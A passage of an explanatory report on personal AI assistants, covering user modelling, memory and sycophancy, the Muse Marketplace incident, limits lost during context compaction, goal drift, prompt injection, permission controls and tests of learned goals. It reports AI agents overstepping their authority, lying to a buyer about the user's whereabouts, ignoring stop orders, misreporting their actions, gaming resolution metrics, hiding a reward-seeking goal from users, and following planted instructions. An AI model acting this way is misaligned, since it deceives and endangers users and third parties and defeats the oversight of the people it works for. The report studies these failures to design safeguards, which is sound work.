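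Both users now ask for the cheapest seat. If the assistant treats the request as evidence about taste, it concludes that the user cares more about money than it thought, and raises $w$. If it raises both weights by 15%, the rich user's becomes 0.115. The extra $510 then subtracts 58.65 points, less than the 60 points the better seat adds, so he still gets the $601 seat. He gets the cheapest seat only when $w$ passes $60/510\approx0.118$. He has to insist more firmly when the assistant believes more strongly that he is rich.

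Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can comfortably afford. This would also explain why a dollar limit works better.

If the assistant treats "cheapest" as a binding constraint, it first finds the lowest price among the flights that meet the request, then uses comfort only to choose between seats at that price. Both users get the $91 seat. The calculation doesn't use the weight $w$, so an error in the user model can't affect the result.

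The assistant still has to decide which flights meet the request. If the man's calendar has a meeting in Chicago at nine, a flight that lands at noon doesn't qualify, however cheap it is. His wealth could influence the choice again at this step, for instance if the assistant ruled out a 6 a.m. departure because people like him don't take them. A designer can prevent this by limiting the assistant to requirements that the man has stated or that are essential to the trip. The assistant should also name any cheaper flight it has excluded and say why.

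An assistant bound by a constraint can still give the user useful information. It can mention that the $91 fare excludes a suitcase and that he took one on each of his last six trips, but it can't treat those facts as permission to buy the more expensive fare.

According to Xu and colleagues, a user's history defines who she is, and her current interaction determines how the assistant should act. This suggests that today's instruction should come first, then standing preferences she has stated, such as "always aisle", and then what the assistant has inferred. The assistant can use an inference to fill a gap that the other two leave, or as a reason to ask her, but not to override either of them. If she has said nothing about price, the assistant can still use what it has inferred, provided it shows her the $91 seat next to its own choice.

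### How memory can make an assistant agree

An assistant's memory of its user can include her beliefs as well as her preferences. The assistant can use "She likes aisle seats" to decide what to book, but "She thinks this fare is refundable" records a belief that may be false, and deferring to it would be sycophantic.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about science, medicine or a moral question. They then asked a model a question to which the misconception suggested a wrong answer. The model had either no history, the full conversation, or notes on the conversation from one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer when given the conversation or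 the notes.

| What GPT-5.2 had to go on | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory. With Mem0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate on moral questions rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. This took few notes; in the runs with GPT-5.2, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 per moral question, about 47 tokens of text.

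Bensal and colleagues mostly blame how the systems extract notes. A full conversation contains both the user's mistake and the assistant's correction, but the notes tend to keep the mistake and omit the correction. When the assistant in the original conversation argued back, the rate with Mem0's notes hardly changed (43.7% to 42.1%), while the rate with Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user then admitted the error, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The systems evidently record what users say about themselves much better than what others tell them.

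The notes in memory also corrected the model on 72–87% of the moral questions and 38–43% of the science questions where it had been wrong and the user's stored view was right. So the model seems to rely heavily on the notes whether or not they are true. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

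The conversations were synthetic and short, with at most four turns for each speaker, so they provide little evidence about long context. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. Excessive agreement tended to rise when the model had context from the user. Memory profiles had the largest effect, with an increase of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the results varied by model and type of context, and some models became more agreeable even with synthetic context unrelated to the user. Context made models reflect a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer that viewpoint accurately.

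The two studies suggest that a long history often makes a model more likely to agree with its user, and that condensing the history into a profile increases this tendency. *PersistBench* (2026) describes three kinds of note that have this effect: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. In the last case, a model repeats the user's plainly wrong opinion because it has a note that the user is an expert.

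A sensible remedy is for a personal assistant to store claims separately from preferences. It should record with each claim who made it, whether anyone corrected it, and whether the user accepted the correction. Before acting on a claim such as "this fare is refundable", the assistant should check the fare rules.

### Telling a change of mind from a mistake

Current assistants are poor at noticing when a note is out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and six memory agents on conversations covering weeks to months, and found that they frequently reused obsolete memories. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that memory kept in files was better than other systems at capturing changes in how users wanted to work with an assistant, but the agent then applied the preferences where they didn't belong. Systems that searched a store of notes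 often failed to find the right one when they needed it, even though they had it.

Suppose an assistant has a note that a woman prefers aisle seats, but her last booking was for a window. She may have changed her mind, the note may have been wrong from the start, or this flight may be an exception. The last booking alone can't show which explanation is right, but the order of her earlier bookings helps. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test with 56 invented users and over 2,000 preferences, requires agents to make this sort of distinction between consistent preferences and irrelevant actions.

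Take ten bookings, six aisle (A) and four window (W), in two possible orders:

- AAAAAAWWWW
- AWAAWAWAWA

One explanation is that she has never had a strong preference and picks the aisle 60% of the time, so the note was an error. The other is that she picked the aisle 90% of the time until some point and 10% of the time afterwards, with the switch equally likely at each of the nine gaps between bookings. The first order of bookings is about 40 times more likely if she changed her mind, while the second order is about 57 times more likely if the note was wrong. Both orders have the same totals, so an assistant that stores only a count, or overwrites its old note each night, loses the evidence it needs to tell the two explanations apart.

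Even 40 to 1 isn't conclusive, because if only one user in 20 changes her seat preference over such a period, the odds of a change fall to about 2 to 1. She may also have taken the last four flights with a child who likes the window. And if the assistant had started to offer window seats first, her choices may reflect its own influence, which is the problem of preference shift discussed earlier. So the assistant has reason to ask her whether her preference has changed, but not to rewrite the note on its own.

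| What the assistant sees | Likely explanation | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| She says she now prefers windows | A change of mind | Follow it at once, and keep the old note with an end date |
| She says she never preferred aisles | An error | Delete the note, and recheck anything derived from it |
| One unusual choice | An exception | Record the circumstances and leave the note alone |
| Old choices fit the note, but several recent ones don't | A change in her or in her circumstances | Ask before the next booking that is hard to undo |
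| Her choices never fitted the note | An error | Stop using the note |
| Her choices changed after the assistant changed what it offered | Possibly the assistant's influence | Offer the options in a neutral order before drawing any conclusion |

To follow these rules, the assistant must be able to trace a belief to its evidence. Coco links each general statement about the user to the dated observations that support it, and updates the links when it revises the statement.

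### When to ask, forget or let a belief lapse

Some beliefs go stale faster than others. A home airport may stay the same for ten years, a monthly budget for a few months, and "in a hurry" for an afternoon. A simple way to handle this is to give each belief a half-life $h$. If the assistant was confident to degree $c$ when it recorded the belief, then after time $t$ it should be confident to degree

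$$P=c\cdot2^{-t/h}.$$

The assistant should ask when $(1-P)\,L>q$, where $L$ is the user's loss from a mistake and $q$ is the annoyance of being interrupted, both in dollars. Suppose it is 90% sure that she wants the aisle, the half-life is 12 months, a wrong seat costs her $50 and a question annoys her as much as losing $10. On the first day the expected loss is $5, so it should book without asking. After about two months the expected loss passes $10, and it should ask. If a mistake would cost $300, it should ask from the start, and if a mistake would cost only $5, it never needs to ask. In practice the numbers are rough guesses, but using them lets the assistant take into account the stakes as well as its uncertainty when deciding whether to ask.

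A belief's expiry clock should restart when the user confirms the belief, not when the assistant uses it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemoryBank, a system that reinforces important memories the agent consults often and lets neglected ones fade. That saves space, but frequent use doesn't make a belief true. A wrong guess about the user's income could grow stronger each time it influenced a purchase, while a nut allergy she mentioned once could fade before the next dinner party. The assistant should ask her before it lets an allergy expire, or any other fact whose loss could injure someone.

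Forgetting on request is harder than deleting a line from the assistant's notes. TIME found that asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user said it, and that Muse has instructions not to point this out. If the message remains, the assistant could find the fact in a later review and write it down again. To forget a fact properly, the assistant has to delete the note and everything derived from it, avoid inferring the fact again, and tell the user which copies remain. The rule against inferring it can name a broad category, such as health, so that the rule doesn't itself record what the user wanted forgotten.

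Users could also stop bad notes before the assistant stores them. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) suggests letting people review and approve candidate entries first, and inspect, edit or delete stored ones at any time. With files that change every hour, users would soon approve entries out of habit, as Meta's executives feared they would with small actions. It makes more sense to ask for approval only when a note is an inference and concerns money, health or another person, and to leave notes such as seat preferences to the expiry rule.

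## Keeping to the user's objective while acting on the internet

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the sale. According to Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026), Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived late at night, all without Robb's knowledge. The story reached a wide audience in October through the Associated Press's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026).

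Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, adds the buyer's side. The buyer, Usman, had brought his wife and daughter, thought throughout that he was writing to Robb, and gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology saying that Robb had "got tied up". Constantin's *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026) reports that Robb found out late that night, after the buyer had left him a negative rating.

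Robb and Meta disagree about what Robb had authorised. He says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, wrote that in similar cases the company had found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb says Muse first asked him about the sale after the buyer had turned up. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, Robb had a standing setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages, but he expected Muse to ask for approval again before any visit. This may explain the disagreement, because permission to send messages can cover sending an address as well as a greeting or a price.

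### What the request left unsaid

| What Muse did | What Robb hadn't specified | A limit that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a low offer | The lowest price he would take | No sale below a set price without approval |
| Agreed to a pickup that evening | When he would be at home | No appointment outside times he has offered |
| Sent his address | Which buyers could have it, and when | No address until he approves the buyer and the time |
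| Told the buyer he was there | Nothing relevant | No statement about his whereabouts without evidence |
| Apologised with an invented excuse | Nothing relevant | No made-up reasons, and tell Robb before replying |

A minimum price would have saved Robb some money, but the family would still have made the trip for a better offer. Either of the next two limits would have kept them at home. The last two rows are different because they don't address gaps in Robb's instructions. Users shouldn't have to tell an assistant not to lie to strangers, so the maker has to supply that rule.

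Stating a limit in a chat afterwards may not be enough either. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb told Muse to stop sharing his address, but Muse shared it again when he tested it with friends. This is evidence from only one man's informal test.

### Which departures users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for cases like this in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted a failure when an agent carried out a task in a way the user hadn't expected, and left out cases where it simply wasn't capable enough. They found 6,623 failures of 23 types. These are some of them:

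| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it hadn't taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Exposed information | 2.5% |
| Met the measure but missed the point | 1.9% |
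| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

The shares describe what people post about, mostly in programming communities, and don't show how often agents fail. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, the types that most of them had experienced bore no relation to the types most common on Reddit. The users also rated the failures they considered hardest to notice as the most serious. A company that relies on complaints will therefore tend to hear least about the failures that users consider most serious.

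The small category of agents that satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose deserves more attention than its share suggests. In one account, a company judged its agent by how quickly it resolved customers' support tickets, and the agent began to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed the fix. An agent can also substitute a measure for the goal within a single errand. "Sell the keyboard" has stages that are easy to count, such as replies sent, offers accepted and pickups arranged, and by those measures Robb's evening was a success. Nobody outside Meta knows what objective Muse was pursuing. But a request that defines success as "the buyer has the keyboard and I have the money" at least makes clear that arranging a pickup is not enough.

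### Limits that vanish from a long task

An agent can also lose a clear limit it was given on its actions. A model can read only so much text at once, so when a task produces too much, the agent's software replaces the older text with a summary. This process, which developers call compaction, can remove the limit from the text the model reads.

The OpenClaw agent that went through Summer Yue's email appears to have failed this way. In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue explains that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction. She sent several messages ordering the agent to stop, but it carried on. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives the same explanation, which comes from Yue.

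*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how often agents break a rule after their history is compacted. Each simulated session gave an agent a rule, then a long series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. One rule was to buy nothing above $100 without approval. With the whole history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. For the spending limit, the rate rose by 43 percentage points.

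Whether the agents broke the rule depended on whether the summary kept it. Chen checked the summaries for five of the models. The agents never broke the rule when it was still in the summary, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. GLM-5.1 seemed unaffected until Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek's model, after which it broke the rules in 53% of sessions.

The effect of compaction also depended on the kind of rule. It raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary rules, such as which channel to use for a report, but by only 6 points for rules against things a model tends to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Most of a personal assistant's limits are arbitrary ones, like Robb's $60 minimum, which a model couldn't learn from its general training.

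Ying, Wu and colleagues (*The Missing Boundary*, 2026) separated the causes in 1,800 simulated runs at Tencent by varying whether the task was urgent, whether the agent's summary left out its limits, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. The agent always had a permitted way to finish the task.

| Limits in the agent's summary | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation |
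|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | 0% |
| Kept | Yes | 9% |
| Left out | No | 0% |
| Left out | Yes | 55% |

Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate in the worst condition from 49% to 61%. In ten further kinds of task, all urgent, agents broke their limits in 62% of runs when the limits were missing from their history, and never when they were present. On the four of these tasks with the highest rates, Ying and colleagues also tested summaries of the history. Agents broke the limits in 87% of runs when the summary left them out and in none when it kept them, so shortening the history did no harm as long as the limits stayed in it.

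Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their 87% measures the damage once a limit is lost, not the chance of losing one. Chen's 30% is closer to that chance, but Chen deliberately used very short summaries. The rule survived 23% of the time when summaries were limited to 15 words, and 88% of the time when the limit was 300.

Both studies support the same fix, which is for the software to store the limits separately and put them back after every compaction. Chen found that this returned violations to 0% and took only about 47 tokens, though he also reports cases where simple versions fail. Where a product puts the rule also matters. Rules in the system message, a block of instructions that the software normally preserves, didn't decay at all, while rules in the user's own messages decayed by 50 points. A user who types a limit into a chat, as Yue did, is putting it in one of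 the least reliable places.

### Measuring goal drift

The agent in those experiments stopped keeping to its limits but still pursued its goal, whereas in goal drift an agent moves away from the goal itself. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, developed an early way to measure this. A model manages a fund in a simulated stock market and is told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. No stock serves both goals. The model then receives news stories and emails that favour the other goal, such as complaints from investors about poor returns, but no instruction to change its goal.

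Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available budget that the model puts into stocks that fit its goal in a run without pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share in a run with pressure. The drift score is

$$GD=\max(\phi_b-\phi_e,\,0).$$

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The score is measured relative to the run without pressure because a model that invests poorly even without pressure hasn't drifted.

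All four models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted from their goal. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly in every case. A second score measured drift through inaction in runs that first gave the model a temporary goal. It recorded how much of the stock bought for that goal the model still held, compared with a run without a temporary goal.

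*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, and with explicit instructions, these models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

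In a harder version, the older model had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and failed to switch back. Most of the newer models recognised the right goal and invested new money towards it, but didn't sell what the older model had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected everything within ten steps.

The handover from one model to the next is the part most relevant to a personal assistant, because its maker will replace the model every few months while the user's history stays. If the old model regularly bought from an expensive shop, the new one may treat that as the user's preference. It may also buy correctly but leave the old subscriptions running. A sensible precaution is to start the new model from the user's stated objective and a list of open commitments, with the old model's actions available for reference but not as examples to follow.

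A simulated fund is very different from someone's inbox, and results from a second setting, a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect of a handover depends heavily on the environment. There are also newer models than these, but Ying and colleagues included GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke its limits in 62% of the urgent runs that omitted them, so a more recent model can still depend on having its limits stated in the text it is given.

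### Text planted in web pages

An assistant's language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as tokens, and nothing reliably marks which tokens are instructions it should follow. Someone can therefore write a page, review or email containing text that looks like an instruction to the model. If the model follows it, the assistant uses the user's accounts to serve whoever wrote the text. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

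Only the user and the other principals should be able to change the task, and the assistant should treat everything else it reads as evidence about the world. It can learn from a hotel's page that breakfast costs $20, but the page can't authorise it to pay for breakfast. This principle is harder to apply than to state, because pages legitimately contain directions. "Pay the deposit to this account" may be a real condition of the booking or an attempt at theft, so the assistant should need the user's approval to pay a new payee, however normal the request looks.

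Training a model to ignore such text helps but offers no guarantee, so many researchers put the protection in ordinary software around the model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes systems that label each piece of data as private or public and stop private data from reaching public destinations. Such a system would treat Robb's address as private and a message to a stranger as public, so it would block the message until Robb released the address. It would do this whether the agent had been tricked, lost an instruction or misjudged what "pickup location" meant. But a page can also mislead an assistant with a false claim about a hotel's cancellation terms, which labels can't detect.

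### Buying from and bargaining with other agents

Sellers can take advantage of an assistant that shops badly, even without planting instructions for it to follow. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues in a team led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents for 100 customers dealt with AI agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents searched, exchanged messages, received proposals and paid. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but did much worse as the number of options grew.

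Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. The researchers also let some businesses use manipulation, from fake credentials to planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of it, but some other models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. All these models are more than a year old, so the rates may well have changed.

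An agent biased towards the first offer can overpay. Suppose three sellers quote $80, $90 and $100 for the same room, in random order. An agent that takes the first quote pays $90 on average, while one that waits for all three pays $80. The bias also changes the sellers' incentives, because they now win customers by answering first rather than by cutting prices. A user can prevent this with a rule such as "get three quotes, or wait until six o'clock".

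Later experiments have tested whether agents respect limits on what they may buy. In one of Ying and colleagues' tasks, an agent handled a purchase from a supplier but had no authority to place a binding order. When its summary left out that limit, it placed the order in 80% of runs. In a similar task, agents paid customer refunds without authority in 48% of runs. When the limits were restored, agents placed no unauthorized orders and paid no unauthorized refunds. An agent can also choose badly within its authority, as when it lets a guess about the user's wealth override a request for the cheapest flight.

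When Muse bargains, it also has to decide what to reveal. Suppose Robb asks $80 for the keyboard but would take $60, and the buyer would pay up to $75. Any price from $60 to $75 suits both, so Robb could get up to $15 more if Muse bargains well. If Muse discloses the $60, the buyer has no reason to offer more. Muse can decline to give the figure without lying about it, as an honest human agent would. Muse also needs a reason to hold out for a higher price. If its maker rewards completed sales whatever the price, accepting the first low offer is the surest way to get the reward.

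### What present products enforce

Most remedies so far need software that can block an action. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, before Muse was released, they also tried five products: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

| Product | What happened when Michael and Roesner set permissions |
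|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | They found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, where it used Gmail freely |
| Claude | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself, such as drafting an email |
| Claude Cowork | They couldn't withdraw its access to a folder within a session |
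| Codex | An AI reviewer could approve actions, but only for all tools or none |

They conclude that the products tend to either require constant approval from users or rely on an AI reviewer that users can't inspect or adjust. Researchers' proposals are better in some respects. Twelve enforce permissions deterministically, so the same action always gets the same answer, and twelve try to spare users the work of writing rules. But only six clearly let users change their minds later. Makers update the products often, so the tests may already be out of date on particular features.

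Default settings can matter more than anything a user chooses. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by Meta employees who were testing or using Muse. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she hadn't connected. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Another employee, who said he had never shared a bank account with Muse, was chatting with it about fishing and tides when it sent him two bank balances. He feared that they belonged to someone else. If they did, no wording of his request could have prevented the error, because the fault would lie in how the product separates its users.

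### Writing the specification

A usable specification has six parts. Here they are for the keyboard, with invented prices and times.

| Part | What it says | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sell the keyboard for as much as possible by Sunday. It's done when the buyer has it and Robb has the money | Robb confirms |
| Hard limits | No sale below $60, and no pickup outside the times he has offered | Software blocks the agent from accepting |
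| Spending and disclosure | Spend nothing. Keep the $60 private. Give the address only to a buyer he has approved | Software holds the address |
| Duties to third parties | Tell buyers that an AI agent is replying. State only what it has checked. Warn them promptly if plans change | The model's instructions, plus checks on a sample of messages |
| When to ask | Before fixing a time, and before taking more than $10 off | An approval screen |
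| When to stop | He says so, a buyer threatens him, or he hasn't confirmed an hour before a pickup | Software outside the model |

The parts aren't listed in order of priority. If the task conflicts with a hard limit, the assistant should follow the limit, even if that means not selling the keyboard. Where possible, a limit should apply to an action that software can recognise, such as accepting an offer, so that it doesn't depend on the model remembering it. If home addresses had been kept in the same separate store as Muse users' passwords and card numbers, the agent couldn't have seen them or passed them on, which would have dealt with Robb's second complaint.

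Duties to third parties are the hardest part to turn into software, because a program can't easily tell whether "I'm here" is true. Someone other than the user also has to specify them, since the user has little reason to write rules that protect a buyer. Usman lost an evening to a sale that Robb hadn't agreed to, and he couldn't have guarded against it because nobody had told him he was dealing with an AI. If the assistant discloses this in its first message, the seller loses almost nothing, and the buyer knows to check with a person before setting out with his family.

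The conditions for stopping have to work even when the model doesn't follow instructions. Yue's stop messages went to the same model that had lost her first instruction. A stop button should end the program or cut off its access to her accounts, whatever the model outputs. A time or money limit can also stop agents that keep running without making progress, the most common complaint in Mittal and colleagues' data. Stopping can also leave people stranded, so the specification should define how the software handles open commitments, such as by sending a standard message that cancels tonight's pickup.

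A user who wants to sell a keyboard won't write out all six parts of the objective. The assistant can draft them from the request and its maker's defaults, then show the user the few lines that matter: the lowest price to accept, the pickup times and who gets the address. Mittal and colleagues suggest a similar step for consequential tasks, a "dry run" that previews the whole job so that the user can correct it before the assistant acts.

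### When to ask

The remaining decisions come up during the task. The earlier rule for stale beliefs, which compares the chance of an error times the loss, $pL$, with the cost of an interruption, $q$, works here with one addition: $a$, the share of errors that the user would catch when asked. The assistant should ask when

$$a\,p\,L>q.$$

Suppose Robb catches 90% of errors and an interruption costs him $2. All the figures below are invented.

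| Step | Chance it's wrong | Loss to Robb | Loss to the buyer | Expected saving from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that the keyboard is available | 1% | $5 | $5 | $0.09 | No |
| Accept $5 below the asking price | 20% | $5 | $0 | $0.90 | No |
| Tell a buyer to set out for a café nearby | 10% | $15 | $40 | $4.95 | Yes |
| Fix a time at his home and send the address | 25% | $80 | $40 | $27.00 | Yes |

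In the café row, whether the assistant should ask depends on whose losses it counts. If it counts only Robb's $15, asking saves $1.35 and isn't worth the interruption. If it also counts the buyer's wasted journey, asking is worthwhile. An assistant that ignores third parties will therefore ask its user too rarely, as well as treat other people badly.

As in the off-switch model, an assistant that is wrongly confident has no reason to ask. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, so Muse could easily have estimated a 1% chance of error. The expected saving from asking would then have been about $1, so Muse wouldn't have asked. The specification should therefore require approval for giving out an address, paying someone new, or doing anything the user can't undo, however confident the assistant is.

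The usual objection, which Meta's executives share, is that people stop reading the prompts. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which users who faced too many requests granted more than they should have. The objection is sound, and the formula can account for it because $a$ falls as the number of prompts rises.

Suppose an assistant takes 40 actions in a day. The expected loss is $0.50 for each of 37 actions and $30 for each of the other three, so the total is $108.50 if it never asks for approval. If it asks about those three only, Robb reads the prompts and catches 90% of the errors. If it asks about all 40, he taps "approve" by reflex and catches only 20%, though each tap costs him just $0.50.

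| Policy | Cost of interruptions | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $108.50 | $108.50 |
| Ask about three | $6 | $27.50 | $33.50 |
| Ask about all 40 | $20 | $86.80 | $106.80 |

Asking about everything is hardly better than never asking, though it looks much safer because the log will record Robb's approval of every step. Asking about three works far better, even if the assistant picks them imperfectly. If it overlooks one of the three, the total is $58.50.

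So the objection is a reason to avoid frequent prompts, but not a few well-chosen ones. Present agents probably ask too little more often than they ask too much. In Mittal and colleagues' data, users complained 276 times that an agent had taken a serious step without asking and 81 times that it had asked needlessly, and survey participants rated needless asking as one of the least serious failures. Angry people post more, which may exaggerate the gap. Training can also produce needless questions, as Cursor found, so a developer has to watch for both too much asking and too little.

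The wording of a prompt also affects $a$. "Allow Muse to send a message?" gives Robb nothing to check, whereas "Send Usman your home address for a pickup at 9.15 tonight, at $45?" includes every fact he would have objected to. If he doesn't answer, the assistant should treat that as a refusal and tell Usman it can't confirm the pickup.

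## Testing which goal the assistant has learned

Limits and approval screens restrict what an assistant can do, but they don't show which goal it has learned. The training record doesn't either, because very different goals can earn the same reward.

Suppose a developer trains a booking assistant on three signals: whether the user keeps the booking, gives it a thumbs up, and comes back. The assistant ends up with high scores. It may have learned to help users, to please them, to keep them as customers, or to raise its score, or it may have learned a set of habits with no single aim. On an ordinary errand, all five lead it to book the same good hotel. To tell them apart, a tester needs situations in which they lead to different actions.

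| Learned goal | A situation that sets it apart | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the user | It finds that its own mistake cost her $40, which she would never notice | Tell her and try to get the money back |
| Pleasing the user | On her last day as a customer, she asks what it thinks of her weak business plan | Praise the plan |
| Keeping the user | She asks it to move her calendar and notes to a rival's assistant | Stall, or leave something out |
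| Raising the score itself | A fault in a test environment lets it edit the file of ratings | Give itself a thumbs up |
| A bundle of habits | The only branch of a familiar hotel chain is out by the airport | Book it anyway, which serves none of the other four goals |

The first three situations work as tests only if the model has no reason to expect to be scored. Otherwise, a model that pursues the score might confess the $40 mistake because it expects honesty to raise its score.

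Habits are the hardest to rule out, since a habit can look like any of the other goals in situations similar to training. One check is to block the assistant's usual response. If it normally offers departing users a discount, the tester can remove that option. A model that aims to keep users will try something else, while one that has only the habit will probably hand over the files.

### Three accounts of what training produces

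Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect, and their answers suggest different places to look. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that training selects a character. To predict what someone will write next, a model needs a working picture of that person, so pretraining teaches it to imitate many people, fictional characters and machines. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each rewarded reply is evidence about what sort of character would have written it.

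In the strictest version of the idea, training works like updating a probability:

$$P(c\mid \text{data})\;\propto\; P(c)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,c),$$

where $c$ is a possible character and $y_i$ is the rewarded reply to situation $x_i$. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 that the Assistant is a candid adviser and not a flatterer, and that a flatterer is 1.2 times as likely to have given each rewarded reply. After 20 such replies, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of the flatterer. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, but it shows how a slight tilt in users' ratings could change the whole character.

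Their best evidence is that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. Models trained to insert security flaws into code also began to express a desire to harm people. Models trained to use archaic names for birds answered as if it were the nineteenth century, and one stated that the United States has 38 states. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the broader change didn't appear, presumably because doing what someone asks doesn't suggest bad character.

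This account predicts that an assistant trained on user behaviour will extend flattery beyond the situations where it was rewarded. A model that received heart reactions for praising holiday photos should also become less candid about users' debts and symptoms, because the same sort of person does both.

Marks and colleagues also describe how an assistant could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. A model trained for engagement might learn a simple mechanism that selects whichever character engages the current user. Asking the assistant about its values would then reveal no problem, so a tester would have to compare the characters that different users meet.

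Yudkowsky and Soares give a second account, which makes no assumption about characters. They argue in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was …* that training produces drives only loosely tied to the reward. An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up preferring smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely many such things at once. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction, yet hardly anyone rushed to use sperm and egg banks when these made it possible to have hundreds of offspring. In their view, good behaviour in training is a balance among drives, which can shift when the AI becomes more capable or gains more control over what it encounters.

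The argument's strength is that it assumes only that many different drives would do equally well in training, not that a particular one will form. An assistant might come to seek whatever accompanied its rewards, such as confirmation pages or a quick "thanks", and behave well until it found another way to get those things. The chatbot that Meta trained on heart reactions, which began saying goodbye for no reason, may be a small example. But Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with far more capable systems, and they predict that behavior will change but don't specify how, so tests of present assistants can hardly refute their account.

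Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it in training, which doesn't by itself make the model value reward. In one example, a person presses a button each time an AI puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the AI's routines for dealing with rubbish. If the AI later learns about the button, its training hasn't given the AI a reason to press the button. On this account, the booking assistant should have tendencies that led to kept bookings, and no interest in the ratings file unless training happened to reward tampering. Cursor's coding agent fits this account well. It learned to issue broken tool calls because its training penalised failed attempts and ignored the broken ones.

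Some recent evidence suggests that some models do pursue reward. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, described a model that Anthropic had studied. When a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it aimed to be helpful. Evans thinks that most sophisticated behaviour in models works through characters, but that reward hacking may come from a motive outside the character. This case is consistent with Turner's argument, which was only that such a motive doesn't arise automatically, but a tester can't assume that the motive is absent.

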